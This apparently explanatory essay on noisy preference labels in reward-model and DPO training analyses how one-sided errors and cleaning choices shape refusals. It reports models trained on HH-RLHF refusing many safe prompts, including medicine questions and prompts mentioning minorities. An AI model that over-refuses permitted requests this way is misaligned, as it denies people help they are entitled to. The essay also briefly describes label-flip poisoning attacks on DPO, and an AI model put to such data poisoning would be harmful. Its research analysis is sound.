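Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 preference pairs, each with one response that answers the user and one that refuses. Half the prompts are dangerous, so the refusal should be preferred. The other half are safe, so the answer should be preferred, and 120 of the safe prompts ask about medicines. Suppose also that 100 labels (10%) are wrong. The table shows how many labels favor the refusal, depending on which labels are wrong.

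| | Safe prompts about medicines (120) | Other safe prompts (380) | Dangerous prompts (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Random errors | 12 | 38 | 450 |
| Errors all favor refusals, spread over safe prompts | 24 | 76 | 500 |
| Errors all favor refusals, only on medicines | 100 | 0 | 500 |

With random errors, the labels still favor the right response by nine to one for every kind of prompt. A reward model that fitted them exactly would score the right response 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9) and rank every pair correctly.

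If the errors all favor refusals, refusals win 600 pairs instead of 500. The damage is worst when the errors share a cause. If some annotators treat any mention of a dose as a danger sign, 100 of the 120 labels on medicines favor a refusal, and the model learns to refuse safe questions about medicines. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce this rule. An audit that reported only the error rate would give 10% in all three cases.

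Random errors still increase the amount of data needed. If a share e of the labels is reversed at random, a response that annotators would choose with probability p is labeled as preferred with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. This pulls every preference toward 50%, so detecting a slight preference takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 6.25 times as many with 30%.

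Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar weakness. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds on the finding that reversing a label shifts that pair's contribution to each training step by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Random reversals therefore weaken the training signal everywhere, but when reversals cause shifts in the same direction, those shifts add up. An attacker can choose which labels to reverse to produce this effect, and annotators who misread a rule can produce it by accident.

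### How much random noise models tolerate

In an early test, Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% (on HH-RLHF) and 95.4% of their best accuracy. On two of the other datasets, every model kept more than 92%. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed. That is generous, because guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept only 78.9% of it.

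Accuracy also does not show the models' loss of confidence. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, which the formula above implies. The models still picked the right response in most pairs, but by smaller margins.

Newer results show a similar gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, of 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 when 25% of the training labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so the actual error rates were lower than these percentages. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the trend predicted by theory persisted even though 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless ones. The simulated annotators erred most often on nearly tied pairs, where a wrong label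 does the least harm.

Language models trained directly on noisy pairs lose more performance. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) measured how often a model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF beat the model it started from. The win rate was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of them reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noise, stayed at 88.2% with 20% reversed and fell to 81.6% with 40%. A developer who faces random errors may therefore gain more from changing the training method than from relabeling.

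These experiments are weak evidence about real annotation errors, which are rarely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts, that reward models memorize the resulting patterns, and that later training amplifies them.

### Reversing a thousand votes against refusals

The LMArena votes against refusals show how much one-sided labels can matter. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 of the pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with unsafe content, reversed the labels so that they favored the refusal, and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data.

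With the original votes, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2. Guessing would get 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. With 1,000 votes reversed, it got 46.2% right. This gain of 37 percentage points is the 37% gain reported in the paper's abstract. Scores for other abilities, including math and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

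But the reversed votes weren't label errors, since the users had broken no rule. Movva and colleagues replaced the users' preferences with a safety standard, then measured the result with a benchmark that applies a similar standard. A company that wants a safe model has good reason to change its policy this way, but the gain shows that the model learned the new policy. The experiment also has no version with the 1,000 pairs deleted, so it can't separate the benefit of adding the new labels from the benefit of removing the old ones.

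### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues coded the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and also trained three older models on the dataset: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked models without extensive safety training so that any refusals the models learned would come from the data. They trained three versions of each model: one on the helpful portion alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

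| Share of prompts refused | Helpful portion | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsafe prompts | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-2 Large, safe prompts | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe prompts | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe prompts | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe prompts | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, safe prompts | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

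The models clearly learned to refuse from the harmless portion, but they also refused many safe prompts. Refusals also depended on who the prompt mentioned. When the researchers inserted different identity terms into prompts about discrimination, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% with "older".

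A program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include replies that apologize for not understanding the question. Such replies became more common after training, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's outputs, compared with 0.1% when it had trained only on the helpful portion. The models were probably imitating the many chosen responses that fail to answer. Some of the replies counted as safe in the table were therefore simply unhelpful.

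The last column shows the effect of removing prompts, not of correcting labels. The filtered dataset contains no new labels, and Chehbouni and colleagues state that it was not meant as an improved version. They removed the prompts to test whether models learn to associate identity terms with harm. The lower refusal rates for GPT-2 and OPT fit that explanation, but the filter also removed examples of refusing, which could lower refusals by itself. Removing the same number of other pairs from the harmless portion would help separate the two explanations.

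### Correct labels or fewer hard pairs?

A cleaned dataset usually contains fewer difficult pairs, and their absence may account for much of the improvement. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on random halves of a dataset, used each model to predict the labels in the other half, and counted the pairs it predicted badly as difficult.

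Discarding the hardest half of the data raised one model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and another's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Reversing the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised the win rates only to 13.1% and 15.9%. Some of the gain from discarding data was due to longer answers, which the judge tends to favor, but a large gain remained after adjusting for length.

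Gao and colleagues also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset. This didn't help, and they concluded that label errors weren't the main problem. The test is weaker evidence than it appears, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three quarters wrong. Discarding hard pairs also discards any mislabeled ones, so that experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing errors. A better comparison would have people check the hard pairs and correct only the labels that break the rules.

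The benefit of discarding difficult pairs may shrink as models improve. In the same study, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Other researchers recommend keeping difficult pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps between the two responses, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) has the model imitate the chosen response in difficult pairs instead of comparing it with the rejected one. Discarding difficult pairs may also discard a minority's views, because these pairs include real differences of judgment.

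*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' responses. In the middle two rows, a majority of six reward models had voted against the original label.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
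| Remove the disputed pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the disputed labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped on only one and halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li read 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague prompts, a fault in the item that changing the label can't fix. Some of the other pairs were already labeled correctly, so reversing them would introduce errors.

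The last row is the hardest to explain if correct labels caused the gains. That method picks prompts by complexity and ignores the labels, yet it raised the scores on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no ground truth for the labels, so their benchmark can't show how many of the disputed labels were wrong.

### Cleaning by the source of the problem

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project from the same laboratory, treated different kinds of label problems in different ways. It used eight reward models to check the labels in HH-RLHF. For 7% of the labels, none of the models ranked the two responses the same way as the label, and for another 19%, only one to three did. Three annotators then relabeled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. They could answer "both are good" or "both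 are bad", options that the original workers did not have.

From these explanations the researchers identified six sources of unreliability:

- mistakes by the original annotator
- questions that depend heavily on personal taste
- different criteria for a good response
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- harmful suggestions in both responses
- false or irrelevant content in both responses

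The researchers reversed the labels that all eight reward models rejected, because mistakes were common among them. They removed pairs with low agreement from the harmless portion, where both responses were often bad, and kept the rest, including most disagreements about taste. An auditor would similarly correct label errors, remove faulty items and keep real differences of judgment, but here the reward models' votes decided how each pair was treated. When the new annotators also disagreed with a label that all eight models had rejected, mistakes explained the disagreement in 64% of cases. Some of the reversed labels were therefore probably correct, or belonged to pairs that relabeling could not fix.

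GPT-4o judged the model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as the original on 77% of 100 prompts, with a margin of error of about eight points. Ties count in favor of the cleaned version, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The result suggests a real improvement, but it doesn't show which of the changes produced it.

Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But they scored each model on its own test set, and the labels in the cleaned test set followed the same reward models that had cleaned the training data. Removing contested pairs and holding the remaining labels to a more uniform standard makes the labels easier to predict, whether or not that standard is right.

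### When the test shares the cleaner's standard

Docta, an older program for cleaning safety labels, shows how much the choice of test matters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* to find labels that conflicted with those of similar texts. It changed an average of about 6% of the labels across 11 datasets. They then trained BERT and GPT-2, two small early language models, as harm classifiers on the original and the cleaned labels.

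Training on cleaned BeaverTails labels instead of the originals raised BERT's accuracy from 88.4% to 92.1% when each version was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on. On a common test set, limited to items whose original and cleaned labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from changing the test. The common test set is fairer, but it can't show whether cleaning helped on the items whose labels changed, because it leaves them out.

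Anthropic's harmless data gave the largest improvement, from 48.0% to 63.2% on the common test set, but many of its label errors came from how the researchers prepared it. The original workers had only compared the two conversations in each pair. The researchers split the pairs and labeled the chosen conversation harmless and the rejected one harmful, so Docta was largely correcting errors introduced by this conversion.

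For a dataset of online comments, people checked 1,000 of the labels that Docta had changed and agreed with the new label for only 415. Training on the cleaned labels still raised BERT's F1 for toxic comments from 47.3 to 53.9, scored against human labels. One possible reason is that 903 of the 1,000 changes were from "not toxic" to "toxic". A classifier trained on them would flag more comments and catch more of the toxic ones, which can raise F1 even if many of the new labels are wrong.

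### The same pairs with different labels

Lyu and Rahmani came closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because they trained one model, Gemma-4-12B, on the same 465 pairs under two sets of labels. In the older set, a language model recorded the prompt's attributes separately for each response, so a pair's label could depend on two different readings of the same request. The newer set used one reading for both responses, which reversed 65 of the labels. They trained the model five times on each set, with matching random seeds.

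The model trained on the newer labels refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 43.8% for the model trained on the older labels. The difference is 2.99 points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 4.15. Refusals of toxic prompts differed by 0.24 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On 443 of the pairs, 93 of the newer labels differed from those of a language model acting as a judge, and the model trained on the newer labels refused harmless prompts 5.1 points less often than the one trained on the judge's labels.

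The pairs and the tests stayed the same, so these differences can't be explained by training on fewer hard pairs or by a change of test. Reversing 14% of the labels was enough to change the model's behavior. But no person established that the newer labels were more accurate. If the reversals mostly favored answers over refusals, they could have reduced refusals regardless of which labels were right.

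The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of pairs or prompts. As in the HH-RLHF experiments, a program counted refusals by matching phrases, and nobody judged whether the answers were safe or useful. Lyu and Rahmani describe the comparison as exploratory.

### A comparison that would isolate the audit

A team could measure the effect of its audit by training the same model on several versions of one dataset. The prompts, responses, training settings and random seeds would stay the same, except that two versions leave out some pairs.

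| Version | Labels or pairs |
|---|---|
| Original | No change |
| Corrected | Label errors confirmed by adjudication are corrected |
| Errors removed | The pairs with those errors are left out |
| Hard pairs removed | As many equally difficult pairs with sound labels are left out |
| Same shift | As many sound labels are reversed, with the same balance between answers and refusals |

The difference between the corrected and original versions is the total effect of the corrections. If removing the mislabeled pairs works as well as correcting them, the correct labels added little. If removing equally hard pairs with correct labels also works as well, the gain came from making the data easier. The last version tests whether the corrections helped because they were right or because they made the model answer more often.

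The test also needs labels that don't depend on the audit. People who took no part in the audit should judge the models' responses using rules written beforehand, without knowing which model produced each response. The prompts should include both dangerous ones and safe ones that sound dangerous. The judges should record whether each response is useful as well as whether it refuses, so that an apology for not understanding doesn't count as safe behavior. If the audit changed the rules, the team should score the models under both the old and the new ones.

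Correcting only the audited sample would probably have no measurable effect on the trained model. In the earlier example, auditors who checked 400 of 20,000 pairs found about 13 errors, so correcting them would change fewer than one label in 1,500. To change the model, the team would have to use the sample to find which kinds of pairs have common, one-sided errors, then relabel every pair of those kinds. If the errors came from annotators who treated any mention of a dose as dangerous, the team would have to relabel every pair about medicines.
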